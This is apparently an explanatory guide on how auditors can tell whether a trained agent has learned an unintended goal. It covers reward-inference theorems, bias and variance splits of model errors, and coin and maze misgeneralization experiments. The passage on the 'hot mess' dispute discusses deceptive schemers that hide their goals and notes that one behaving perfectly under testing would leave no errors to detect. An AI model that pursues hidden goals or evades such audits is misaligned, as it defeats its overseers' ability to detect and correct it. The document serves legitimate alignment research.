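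- **(−p_g, −R_π)** The reward is −1 for doing whatever π does and 0 otherwise, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. The agent hates everything it does and always makes the worst choice.

The last pair reverses both the planner and the reward, which leaves the behaviour unchanged for any pair. If we define the reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. For example, a chess player who wins every game may be trying to win and choosing good moves for that goal, or trying to lose and choosing the worst possible moves for that goal.

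### Why simplicity doesn't select the true pair

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest theory, as scientists usually do when several fit the same data, doesn't solve the problem here. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity, or K.

Take the simplest pair (p, R) that is compatible with the behaviour. A program that produces this pair needs only a short extra instruction, "apply p to R", to produce π. Another short instruction turns π into any of the three degenerate pairs. If the extra instructions have total length c, then

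K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

and the same holds for the other two. The degenerate pairs are therefore always close to the simplest. By similar reasoning, the reversed pair (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R), since it takes only a few symbols to change the signs. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that favours the true pair, so the result assumes a reasonable language in which these instructions are short.

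Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the pair most people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account of a person has to state how strong each bias is in each situation and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what is rational, which differ between cultures and even in one person from one occasion to the next.

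This part of the argument is weaker. The true pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, with the degenerate pairs slightly longer. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves the probability of an explanation. If reversing the signs took three extra bits, the reversed pair would be eight times less likely than the true one, and if it took twenty, about a million times less likely. The number of bits depends on the language the programs are written in, which shouldn't determine an auditor's verdict. The conjecture also relies on facts about human psychology that may not apply to an agent in a simple video game, whereas the proofs about degenerate and reversed pairs apply to any policy.

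Other measures of simplicity do little better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the habit pair is still among the simplest when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. So are the other two pairs if planners may read the code that computes the reward. Requiring a simple reward doesn't help, because no reward is simpler than zero, and neither does requiring a simple planner, because the greedy planner is very simple. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but should still allow others that divide the complexity more evenly.

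### The coin agent written three ways

Let π be the behaviour of the coin agent on the 100 levels, including the five in which it didn't reach the end. The auditor can write it in at least these ways:

| Account | Reward R | Planner p | The five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational end-seeker | 1 for reaching the right-hand end | Finds a good route, with occasional slips | Slips |
| Mistaken coin-seeker | 1 for reaching the coin | Finds a good route to where it takes the coin to be, which is always the right-hand end, with occasional slips | Slips |
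| Fixed habit | 0 everywhere | Returns π whatever the reward | Part of the habit |

All three produce the same 95 successes and five failures. So does the reversed end-seeker, which tries to avoid the end but nearly always chooses the worst possible moves for doing so. That account is far-fetched, but none of the 100 results counts against it.

The four hypotheses also divide π into a planner and a reward, in four different ways. A random slip combines the intended reward with a noisy planner, and a missing skill combines it with a defective planner. A rule without a goal is the pair (p_π, 0). A different goal combines another reward with a competent planner. The theorem therefore guarantees that some version of each hypothesis will fit whatever the auditor observes.

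She can still learn from tests, because she has seen only 100 levels and hasn't yet allowed every possible planner. If the agent is seeking the coin but is mistaken about where it is, correcting the mistake should change its route, whereas the correction should make no difference if the agent is seeking the end. If she makes the coin easier to see and the agent still runs past it, a defender of the coin-seeking explanation can say that the agent mistook the coin for scenery, and can offer another excuse after the next test. Each excuse attributes more of the behaviour to the planner, until the planner produces π by itself and the goal of seeking the coin explains none of it.

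The auditor can prevent this by describing the planner before the test. She writes down what she thinks the agent can perceive and do, which mistake she attributes to it, and what would correct that mistake. If the prediction fails, she counts the failure against the hypothesis.

### Whether weights and training history help

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about people, whose brains nobody can read in enough detail and whose wants nobody designed. An auditor of a neural network has its weights and may also have a complete record of its training. These might seem to supply the assumption that is needed, in addition to behaviour, to infer the network's goal.

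An example from an appendix to their paper supports this idea. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his behaviour that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and her call fits both. But if Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimated its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when they were high or low.

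Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest. A trained network's variables have no names, so the auditor has to decide which group of units represents the coin and which represents what the agent is trying to reach. The second group may not exist. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brains tracked their progress through a task without representing a particular goal.

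Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a network's goal can be read from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. It did no better than chance. They conclude that different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, so that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. That is a lot to conclude from one experiment with raw weights, since running the networks on a few examples of each task could presumably have shown which task each had learned.

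An auditor can also alter the network. Suppose she changes some units and the coin agent starts running to the left. She may have changed its goal or its planner. The behaviour fits both explanations, by the same reasoning as in the proof of the first theorem, because even if the goal stayed the same, one planner fits the behaviour before the change and another fits it after. To conclude that she changed only the goal, she has to assume something about what those units do. This assumption is much narrower than "this agent is roughly rational", and she can check it by making the same change in many other levels.

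The mistaken coin-seeker differs from the end-seeker partly in where it believes the coin is, so the agent's beliefs are another unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's model of the world, which limits what anyone can predict about the agent in new conditions. Internal evidence could help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges an agent's actions against its internal beliefs as well as against the facts. If the coin agent's network correctly represented the coin's mid-level position and used that information to jump over it, the mistaken coin-seeker explanation would be hard to defend.

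The training record contains the reward the engineers used, which has no counterpart in the human case. But that reward depends only on what the agent does, so two pairs that produce the same behaviour earn the same reward at every step. Training therefore can't favour the end-seeker over its reversed twin, or over a habit with the same effects. The record does make some explanations more plausible. For instance, the coin never moved in training, so the agent had no reason to learn to look for it.

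One could also try to learn how planners work from cases where the reward is known, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does. It mentions earlier researchers who estimated a driver's skill by assuming that she did not want to hit obstacles. An auditor might train comparison agents on levels with the coin in varied places, then study how the agents that seek coins behave when they fail. This assumes that the suspect agent's planner resembles theirs. She would also need to confirm that the comparison agents had learned the goal she rewarded, which is the same question she has about the original agent.

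The weights and the training record therefore give the auditor much new evidence, but she still has to make assumptions. Instead of a general assumption about rationality, she needs specific ones about what certain units do or how similar two agents are, and she can test those.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl and colleagues simplify the problem by fixing the planner: they assume that agents always act optimally for whatever goal they have. They then ask which goals cannot be distinguished in the training environment. They use the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where the training objective U and another objective Ũ have exactly the same optimal policies throughout training, as "reach the coin" and "reach the end" did.

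The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even when the agent's behaviour is completely known. Goal-environment ambiguity depends only on the training environment and the two goals, so developers can look for it before they train anything. An auditor who vaguely suspects that the agent "may have learned something else" can use the definition to search for particular goals that would have earned full reward in training.

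She also needs to know how much damage each of those goals could do. Friedl and colleagues say that Ũ diverges substantially from U if, under some possible change in conditions, every policy that is best for Ũ scores very poorly on U. Their definition covers proxies that are unrelated to the intended goal outside training because, unlike Bellot and colleagues, they don't require the two goals to stay correlated when conditions change.

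Friedl and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is optimal for U in training and optimal for Ũ in the new conditions. An agent that reaches the end in 95 levels out of 100, when it could have reached it in all of them, doesn't strictly qualify. Their definition of ambiguity also excludes some dangerous proxies, because it requires that exactly the same policies be optimal for both goals. Suppose the reward doesn't depend on how long the agent takes, and consider the goal "touch every platform, then take the coin". In levels where this is possible, every policy that achieves it earns full reward, but so do many policies that skip the platforms. The environment therefore doesn't count as ambiguous between the two goals, even though training would never penalize an agent that had learned the longer one. An auditor should therefore list any goal that an agent could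 pursue in training without losing reward.

Sometimes the training record favours the unintended goal. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every optimal agent will reproduce the evaluator's judgements, including the mistaken ones. If the engineer in the code-labelling example had regularly passed one kind of faulty code, a network that gave correct labels would have lost reward on that code. The auditor should therefore check a sample of the training labels for recurring mistakes before deciding how seriously to take "give the engineer's label" as a rival goal.

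## Testing whether the errors are random or consistent

The coin agent failed to reach the right-hand end in five of its 100 levels. The auditor suspects random slips. This is the easiest of her four hypotheses to test because she can rerun those five levels. If the agent gets through four of them, she has some evidence of slips. If it gets stuck in the same places, something about those levels probably causes the failures.

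A single rerun is weak evidence, so she should give the model each input many times and compare the outputs. With a language model, she should also vary details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the phrasing of a question or the order of the answer options. She needs to record which wording produced which output, because a model may give the same wrong answer a hundred times to one wording and the right answer to another.

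### Splitting the error in two

Suppose she scores each answer s as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and s̄ is the average score on one prompt over many attempts. The average squared error on that prompt then splits exactly into two parts:

average of (1 − s)² = (1 − s̄)² + average of (s − s̄)²

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. She adds up each part over all the prompts and computes

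error-incoherence = total variance / total error

If model A fails each of 100 prompts 30% of the time, its average score on every prompt is 0.7. The squared bias is then 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. These add up to an error of 0.30, so the error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7.

Model B always fails the same 30 prompts and always passes the other 70. On each prompt it fails, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0. Its average error over the 100 prompts is also 0.30, but all of it is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. If the auditor ran each prompt only once, she would see about 30 failures from either model and couldn't tell the models apart.

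A few repetitions are not enough either. The average of three attempts varies by chance, and the formula includes some of that variation in the bias. With three attempts per prompt, model A's error-incoherence would be measured at about 0.47 instead of 0.7. With 30 attempts, it would be about 0.68.

Pass-or-fail scoring also ignores what a model does when it fails. If a model fails a prompt with probability p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence for that prompt is 1 − p, which depends only on how often the model fails. A network that gives a different wrong answer every time it sees 68 + 57 would get an error-incoherence of 0, as if it were perfectly consistent.

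The auditor should therefore score the answers themselves where she can. On a four-option test, she can write each answer as a list of four numbers, 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and measure squared distances between the lists. A model that always picks the same wrong option still gets 0, but one that picks at random among the three wrong options now gets one third.

### A goal that appears at random

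Model C does the intended task on most attempts, but on a random 30% of them it pursues another goal and fails.

| Model | Behaviour | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slips on a random 30% of attempts at every prompt | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| B | Always fails the same 30 prompts | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Pursues another goal on a random 30% of attempts at every prompt | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.7 |

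Models A and C have the same scores, although C is the one the audit was meant to find. Scoring the answers themselves helps only a little. If A's errors fall evenly on the three wrong options and C always picks the wrong option that serves its goal, A gets 0.8 and C gets 0.7, so C's errors still look mostly random by this ratio. Listing the wrong answers would show the difference much more clearly, as long as the same answer serves C's goal each time.

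A majority vote doesn't distinguish the two models either. Taking the majority of 11 attempts lowers the failure rate from 30% to about 8% for both. An improvement like this, or like the one Hägele and colleagues got by averaging o4-mini's answers, shows that the errors vary between attempts, but it would look the same if some of them served a goal.

### Errors in longer attempts

Hägele and colleagues carried out this test on a large scale. They used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, all of which date from mid-2025 or earlier and are well behind current systems. The main tasks were:

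- **GPQA and MMLU**, multiple-choice tests of graduate-level science and of general knowledge.
- **SWE-bench**, in which an agent repairs reported faults in real software and a set of automatic tests checks the result.
- **Model-Written Evals**, questions about matters such as whether the model would accept being switched off.

They collected at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples before each question and took three answers with each set, so the variance they measured includes the effects of both random word choice and sensitivity to the examples.

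For the multiple-choice tests, their main measure of error was cross-entropy rather than squared error:

CE(y, f) = −Σ y[c] log f[c]

Here f[c] is the probability the model gives to option c, and y[c] is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The error is therefore small when the model gives the right option a high probability. Its average over many attempts also splits in two:

average CE(y, f) = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average KL(f̄ ‖ f)

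KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. f̄ is the geometric mean of the model's answer probabilities over all attempts, rescaled to sum to 1. The first term corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance. For example, if a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.9 on one attempt and 0.1 on the next, its average error is about 1.20. f̄ gives each option 0.5, the bias term is 0.69 and the variance term is 0.51, so the error-incoherence is about 0.42.

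The error-incoherence value depends heavily on the measure. When a model answers with only a single letter, the other options have probability zero, which has no logarithm, so Hägele and colleagues add 10⁻¹² to each probability. Under a logarithmic measure with this adjustment, model A would have an error-incoherence above 0.999 instead of 0.7. The paper reports similar trends across its measures, but an auditor shouldn't compare values from different measures.

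Their firmest result is that error-incoherence rises with longer reasoning or more actions. They found this by sorting the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. The pattern held for all the models and kinds of task, although the slopes differed. On SWE-bench, for instance, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence and had the steepest rise.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median for that question and those with less. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

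This comparison holds the question fixed, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. Perhaps a long argument can make more answers to a question seem plausible than a short one can. Long attempts would then give more varied answers because of the question, whatever model was answering it. Or an attempt may run long because the reasoning has already gone wrong.

An experiment that deliberately changed the length of the reasoning supports this caution. When the researchers set the models to allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length by itself made errors inconsistent, error-incoherence should have risen. The researchers suggest that allowing more reasoning gives a model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes, but say they did not establish the mechanism.

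An auditor can use the correlation without knowing its cause. Failing a long task in a different way on each attempt is fairly normal for models of this kind and suggests nothing about a hidden goal, but a failure that recurs in the same way across attempts deserves a closer look.

### Larger models

The effect of model size is much less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the Qwen3 models got bigger, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

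The paper adds two other kinds of evidence about size and intelligence. One is a survey from a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author of the paper, who proposed that more intelligent entities tend to be more of a "hot mess", with behaviour that serves no consistent goal. Four people listed a total of 60 animals, humans, organisations and machine-learning models. Five others ranked them by intelligence and another six by coherence. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The survey measures the opinions of eleven people, so it is poor evidence about the errors of a network.

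The other is an experiment in which the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that searches step by step for the lowest value of a function. The function was

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

which is shaped like a stretched bowl in four dimensions, with its lowest point at b. They generated 20,000 sequences in which a hand-written optimizer moved towards b in steps of fixed length, and trained networks of between 47,000 and 5 million weights to predict the next step. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. The bias measured how far the end points were from b on average, and the variance measured how widely they were scattered. Bigger networks had less of both, but the bias shrank much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

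This result suggests one way a model's competence could lag behind its goal. But the variance came entirely from using different starting points. The networks always chose their most probable next symbol, so each starting point led to the same path every time. An auditor who reran one starting point a thousand times would find no variance and would record every error as perfectly consistent.

### The dispute over the ratio

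*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a sharply critical post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that "incoherence" is a misleading name for a ratio of two kinds of error. In its example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, so nearly all of its error is variance. The critic asks why this should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue goals contrary to people's interests. A broken model that always gives the same output would count as extremely coherent.

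Sohl-Dickstein replied that the first model would be in a much better position than one whose errors were mostly bias, because any wrong goal it pursued would at least vary from one run to the next. He accepted the point about the broken model.

The critic is right that the ratio does not measure the absolute size of the bias. Suppose a developer improves model A until its variance drops from 0.21 to 0.01 but its squared bias stays at 0.09. Its error-incoherence falls from 0.7 to 0.1, so the model now looks far more like one with a wrong goal, although its consistent error has not changed. An auditor should therefore report the squared bias and the variance separately, and treat the ratio as a summary of them. A small bias can still matter if it consists of one rare and very harmful action.

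One of the paper's authors, replying under the post, agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper mostly uses "error-incoherence". The author also mentioned a different property that the paper did not measure, which is whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. The difference matters in a case like Model C, whose behaviour is unpredictable from one attempt to the next. During an attempt in which it pursues the other goal, everything it does may still serve that goal.

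The post also argues that the paper in effect assumes away deceptive schemers, models that hide their own goal and behave well while being watched. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures" because it would consistently bring about a particular unwanted outcome. That is true of a schemer that acts on its goal at every opportunity. One that acted on its goal at random, like model C, would produce mainly variance. A schemer that behaved perfectly during the test would make no errors to split into bias and variance.

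According to the critic, most of the experiments show that larger models are at least as coherent as smaller ones. With Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein says the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, since the survey and the synthetic optimizer both show a clear rise and only the language-model results are mixed. But only the language-model results come from repeating questions to a language model, so they should count the most for an auditor. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, which seems fair.

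Their forecast that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like pursuit of a wrong goal is harder to support. The experiments measured errors on tasks with known answers, which the models were mostly trying to give. None of the models was known to have a different goal, so the experiments couldn't show what such a model's errors would look like. Sohl-Dickstein responds that measured trends have often extended from small models to large ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. That preference is reasonable, but a trend in how models get science questions wrong may not predict what a model does when it has a reason to act against its instructions.

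### Where consistent errors come from

A large squared bias means the errors have a pattern, but as with the upside-down agent, the pattern need not reflect a goal. In the optimizer experiment, the smallest networks stalled well short of the lowest point, but that is no reason to think they had a goal of stopping there. The LessWrong critic similarly distinguishes bias in that experiment due to a lack of ability from bias due to an inclination to do something else.

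The fault may also be in the answer key. Hägele and colleagues assume that their questions contain no wrong labels. If a key contained a wrong label, a model that always gave the true answer would appear consistently wrong on that question, so an auditor should check the key before looking for an explanation in the model.

The paper divides bias into two sources:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

The first is the average difference between the model's behaviour and the objective the developers trained it on. ("Mesa" comes from a term for an optimizer that arises inside a trained model.) The second is the difference between that training objective and what the developers intended. The coin agent's error is an example of the first, because the agent was rewarded for getting the coin but ran past it. A code-labelling network that reproduces a careless engineer's mistakes is an example of the second,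 because training rewarded it for reproducing them.

Repeating the input can't separate these two sources of bias, because it reveals only their combined effect. The auditor has to compare the outputs with the reward or labels used in training as well as with the intended task. Hägele and colleagues believe the second source was negligible in their own tasks. They worry that it would come to dominate as models improve if developers train on a poorly chosen objective, because better training reduces the variance and the first source of bias but makes the model follow the wrong objective more closely.

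All of this requires a known right answer. When the researchers removed the answer options from the safety questions and let the models reply freely, they could turn the replies into vectors and measure their spread, but they had no target from which to measure bias. They concede in their blog post that this limits what the method can reveal about open-ended goals and hidden objectives, which are often what auditors worry about most.

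### Deterministic networks and hidden conditions

When a network runs without random choices, its sampling variance is zero, so its error-incoherence is also zero, whatever caused its errors. If imprecise weights make the coin agent mistime a jump and the agent always takes its most probable move, it will mistime that jump on every rerun of the level. The test would count this as bias, although it is implementation noise.

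In that case the auditor has to vary the input a little instead of repeating it. She could move one platform slightly, or change one number in a sum by one. If the error comes and goes with no pattern across these variants, noise is a good explanation. If it depends on some feature they share, the error is systematic.

Changing the inputs creates a new risk, because a pattern can disappear when she pools the results. Suppose she tries one question in ten wordings, ten times each. The model fails every time with three of the wordings and never with the other seven. Over all 100 attempts, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, exactly as for model A. To see the difference, she can divide the variance again:

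variance = average variance within each wording + variance between the wordings' averages

For model A, nearly all of the 0.21 is within the wordings. For this model it is all between them, so its errors follow a condition that has nothing random about it. She can then look for what the three wordings have in common. (Analysts who score circuit descriptions by an average over many inputs can hide a pattern in the same way.)

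She can divide the results only by conditions she thought to record. If model C's "random" 30% depended on something else, such as the date in its instructions or something it wrote early in its reasoning, its errors would look random until someone sorted the attempts by that feature.

Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. If a model does something on 1% of attempts, 30 attempts at the same prompt have about a 74% chance of missing it, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Hägele and colleagues found that 30 answers per question gave stable estimates over a whole test, but not necessarily for individual questions. An auditor investigating one alarming output therefore needs many more than 30 attempts at that prompt. If the behaviour depends on a cue that is missing from her prompts, repeating them will not reveal it.

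## Testing whether the errors serve another goal

If the coin agent runs past the coin in the same way in almost every repeated test, a random slip is an unlikely explanation. The agent may still lack a skill, follow a rule that serves no goal, or pursue a goal that nobody intended. To find out which, the auditor builds a distinguishing environment, a test situation in which the intended goal and a proxy goal require different behaviour. She then measures how well the agent achieves each goal.

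### Building a distinguishing environment

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines such environments for games made up of many levels. Let V(π) be the reward that a policy π can expect in a level under the intended goal, and V* the highest expected reward that any policy can get there. A level is distinguishing if, for some policy π that is best for the proxy goal,

V* − V(π) > C

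where C is a shortfall large enough to matter. If every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, the level is non-distinguishing, and training on it can never discourage the proxy.

This definition is a little too loose for an audit because of the word "some". In one of the paper's environments, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. Suppose walls seal off the corner. Every policy then does equally badly on the proxy goal, including one that avoids the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing. But if the mouse misses the cheese in this level, the auditor has no reason to think it was trying to reach the corner. The researchers wanted levels to train on, and this one would still discourage the mouse from ignoring the cheese. An auditor should choose levels in which the agent can reach both targets and the best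 route to one doesn't run through the other.

She should change as little as possible. Moving the coin leaves the platforms and enemies as they were, but if she also changed the background, the agent might fail because it couldn't make out the coin. She also needs to decide what ends an attempt. In another of the paper's mazes, the attempt ends as soon as the mouse reaches either the cheese or a dish, so it can reach only one of them. If an attempt can continue after the agent reaches one target, she can record which target it reached first and how often it reached neither.

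The scores are hard to interpret without baselines. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would pick up a coin it couldn't see. Their agent missed the coin less often than this estimate predicted, so the coin may have had some influence on it. An agent that moves at random provides another baseline. An agent trained on levels that distinguish the goals shows what score is achievable, since a random generator may produce some unsolvable levels.

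### Three scores

The auditor needs the agent's return on the intended goal, its return on the proxy goal, and its skill in levels where the two goals agree. The scores below are invented and show the percentage of levels in which a coin agent reached the target.

| Agent | Goals agree: coin at the end | Distinguishing levels: coin | Distinguishing levels: end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin | 95 | 95 | 10 |
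| Seeks the end | 95 | 10 | 90 |
| Gets stuck when the coin moves | 95 | 10 | 10 |
| Always presses "right" | 20 | 10 | 90 |

An auditor who measured only how often the agents reached a moved coin could not tell the last three apart. The proxy score separates the end-seeker from the agent that gets stuck, but it can't replace the coin score because the coin-seeker and the stuck agent both rarely reach the end.

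The agent that always presses "right" has the same scores as the end-seeker in the distinguishing levels, which have few obstacles in this example. Its score of 20 on ordinary levels shows that it never learned to play. Without that score, the auditor would conclude that it was competently pursuing a goal, when the levels were just easy. She can reduce this risk by making the distinguishing levels as hard as the ordinary ones.

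Real agents don't always fit into one row. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so shields were useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, but it didn't ignore the apples. Shah and colleagues place its goal somewhere between "collect shields while there are monsters" and "always prefer shields". The baseline matters because even an agent moving at random picks up some shields. Once the monsters were gone, the agent trained on 200-step episodes collected shields at about the random rate.

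### The coin and maze experiments

Langosco and colleagues describe their experiments as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. To see how firmly the coin agent had learned the wrong goal, they trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels made the agent go for the coin much more often.

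"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" counts two kinds of failure. If the agent dies or gets stuck, the failure is one of capability, and if it reaches the end without the coin, the failure is goal misgeneralization. But the paper counts capability failures on levels like those in training, and misgeneralization on levels with a randomly placed coin. An auditor should count both on the levels with a randomly placed coin, because an agent may also die more often there.

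The same paper reports three experiments in mazes:

- **A fixed place.** A mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese vary within a region around the corner during training. The agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large, although the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese.
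- **Colour or shape.** An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.
- **Keys and chests.** An agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

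Choosing the gem is an error only if the designers meant "line" and not "yellow thing", so the auditor has to ask them which they meant.

Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might explain the same behaviour. The coin agent, for instance, might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. They tested this by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent got there, it went through the wall and continued to the right, so it was not trying to reach the wall.

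This experiment also shows why auditors should be careful about inferring an agent's goal from one part of its network. The agent was trained with an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. Someone who took the critic's values as the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

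The result rules out the goal "reach the wall", but the agent could still be following the rule "press right and jump over things", which involves no goal. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as pursuing a "move right" objective, and its skill with obstacles makes that description reasonable. A dead end that forced the agent to turn back would better test whether it has that objective or only follows the rule.

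### What counts as competence

Langosco and colleagues classify a case as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and, using the calculation by Orseau and colleagues, the agent description predicts its moves better than the device description. They tested this in a small grid, treating every accessible square as a possible goal. One policy reliably went to where the goal had been in training, and its calculated probability of being an agent was 0.9999. The probability was about 0.07 for another policy, which had memorized a single route and moved at random elsewhere.

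For an error to count as goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues require that the model score near-optimally on some non-trivial task and that it could do the intended task. Suppose the coin agent can't recognize a coin away from the wall but runs to the end with great skill. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would do so only if a little extra training were enough to make the agent collect coins. An auditor can test this by training a copy of the agent. The result would help a developer estimate how much work a repair would take, but it wouldn't reveal which goal the original agent had.

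### Ruling out incapacity

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares ways of training agents to avoid proxy goals. The standard method draws levels from a fixed mixture, and the researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in it from 0% to 100%. In two of their three environments, agents misgeneralized until this share reached about 10%. In the third, the maze with the dish, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in the coin game therefore can't be assumed to be enough for other tasks.

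The most useful part of the study for an auditor is its check on whether the agents' errors came from incompetence. Agents that rarely saw distinguishing levels in training scored badly on them, but they might have been bad at the task in general. The researchers therefore also measured return on non-distinguishing levels and proxy return on distinguishing ones. In both cheese environments, agents from every training method did well on levels where the goals agreed. On the distinguishing levels, proxy return rose where return on the intended goal fell, so the mice that missed the cheese could still find their way to the corner or the dish.

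In a version of keys and chests, the researchers found it hard to write down the proxy as a reward, so they measured the average number of keys the mouse was carrying instead. The distinguishing levels had only three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys had collected too many. The check also revealed poor skill in agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests, which did badly when keys were scarce.

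This is good evidence that most of the low scores came from pursuit of a proxy. It would be stronger if the researchers had reported both scores level by level, because averages over 256 levels don't show whether a mouse reached the corner in the same levels where it missed the cheese. The results also don't indicate how often agents learn a proxy instead of the intended goal, because the researchers made the dish especially prominent to produce clear cases. The mouse's input included six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's.

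### Predicting the goal from the training history

Predicting the likely proxies from how a model was trained would save an auditor a lot of work. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do this for agents that learned to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents learned to seek one object, such as a red cross. Others then had a second stage of training with a different object. In the main analysis, they tested 108 agents in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes per agent for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

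If the agents had simply broken down in unfamiliar mazes, their choices should have formed no consistent order. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that

P(agent picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would pick more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, so the agents had fairly coherent preferences, even between objects that had never appeared together in training. This doesn't show that the agents planned, because a simple rule such as "approach anything cross-shaped" could also produce coherent preferences.

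Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues tested mostly followed colour. An auditor therefore can't assume that different agents will prefer the same kind of feature. Preferences from the first stage of training also tended to persist through the second. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the new feature less than it would have otherwise.

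Brown and Young then built a model that predicts preferences from the training history alone. It represents what an agent values by ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on object g, the predicted value of another object h is approximately

value(h) = (1/τ) × (h · SSᵀg) / (g · SSᵀg)

Here g and h are lists of features, the matrix S describes how readily the network learns each feature and how readily it confuses that feature with others, and τ is a constant fitted to the data. As an invented example, suppose SSᵀ gives colour a weight of 1 and shape a weight of 4, with no confusion between features, and 1/τ is 5. After training on a red cross, a black cross has a value of 5 × 4/5 = 4 and a red ring has a value of 5 × 1/5 = 1. The agent should then pick the black cross about 95% of the time, according to the formula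 for choices.

The researchers fitted 57 such constants to a larger set of 298 agents, each with 4.8 million weights. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version fitted to agents trained without distracting objects also worked for agents trained with them.

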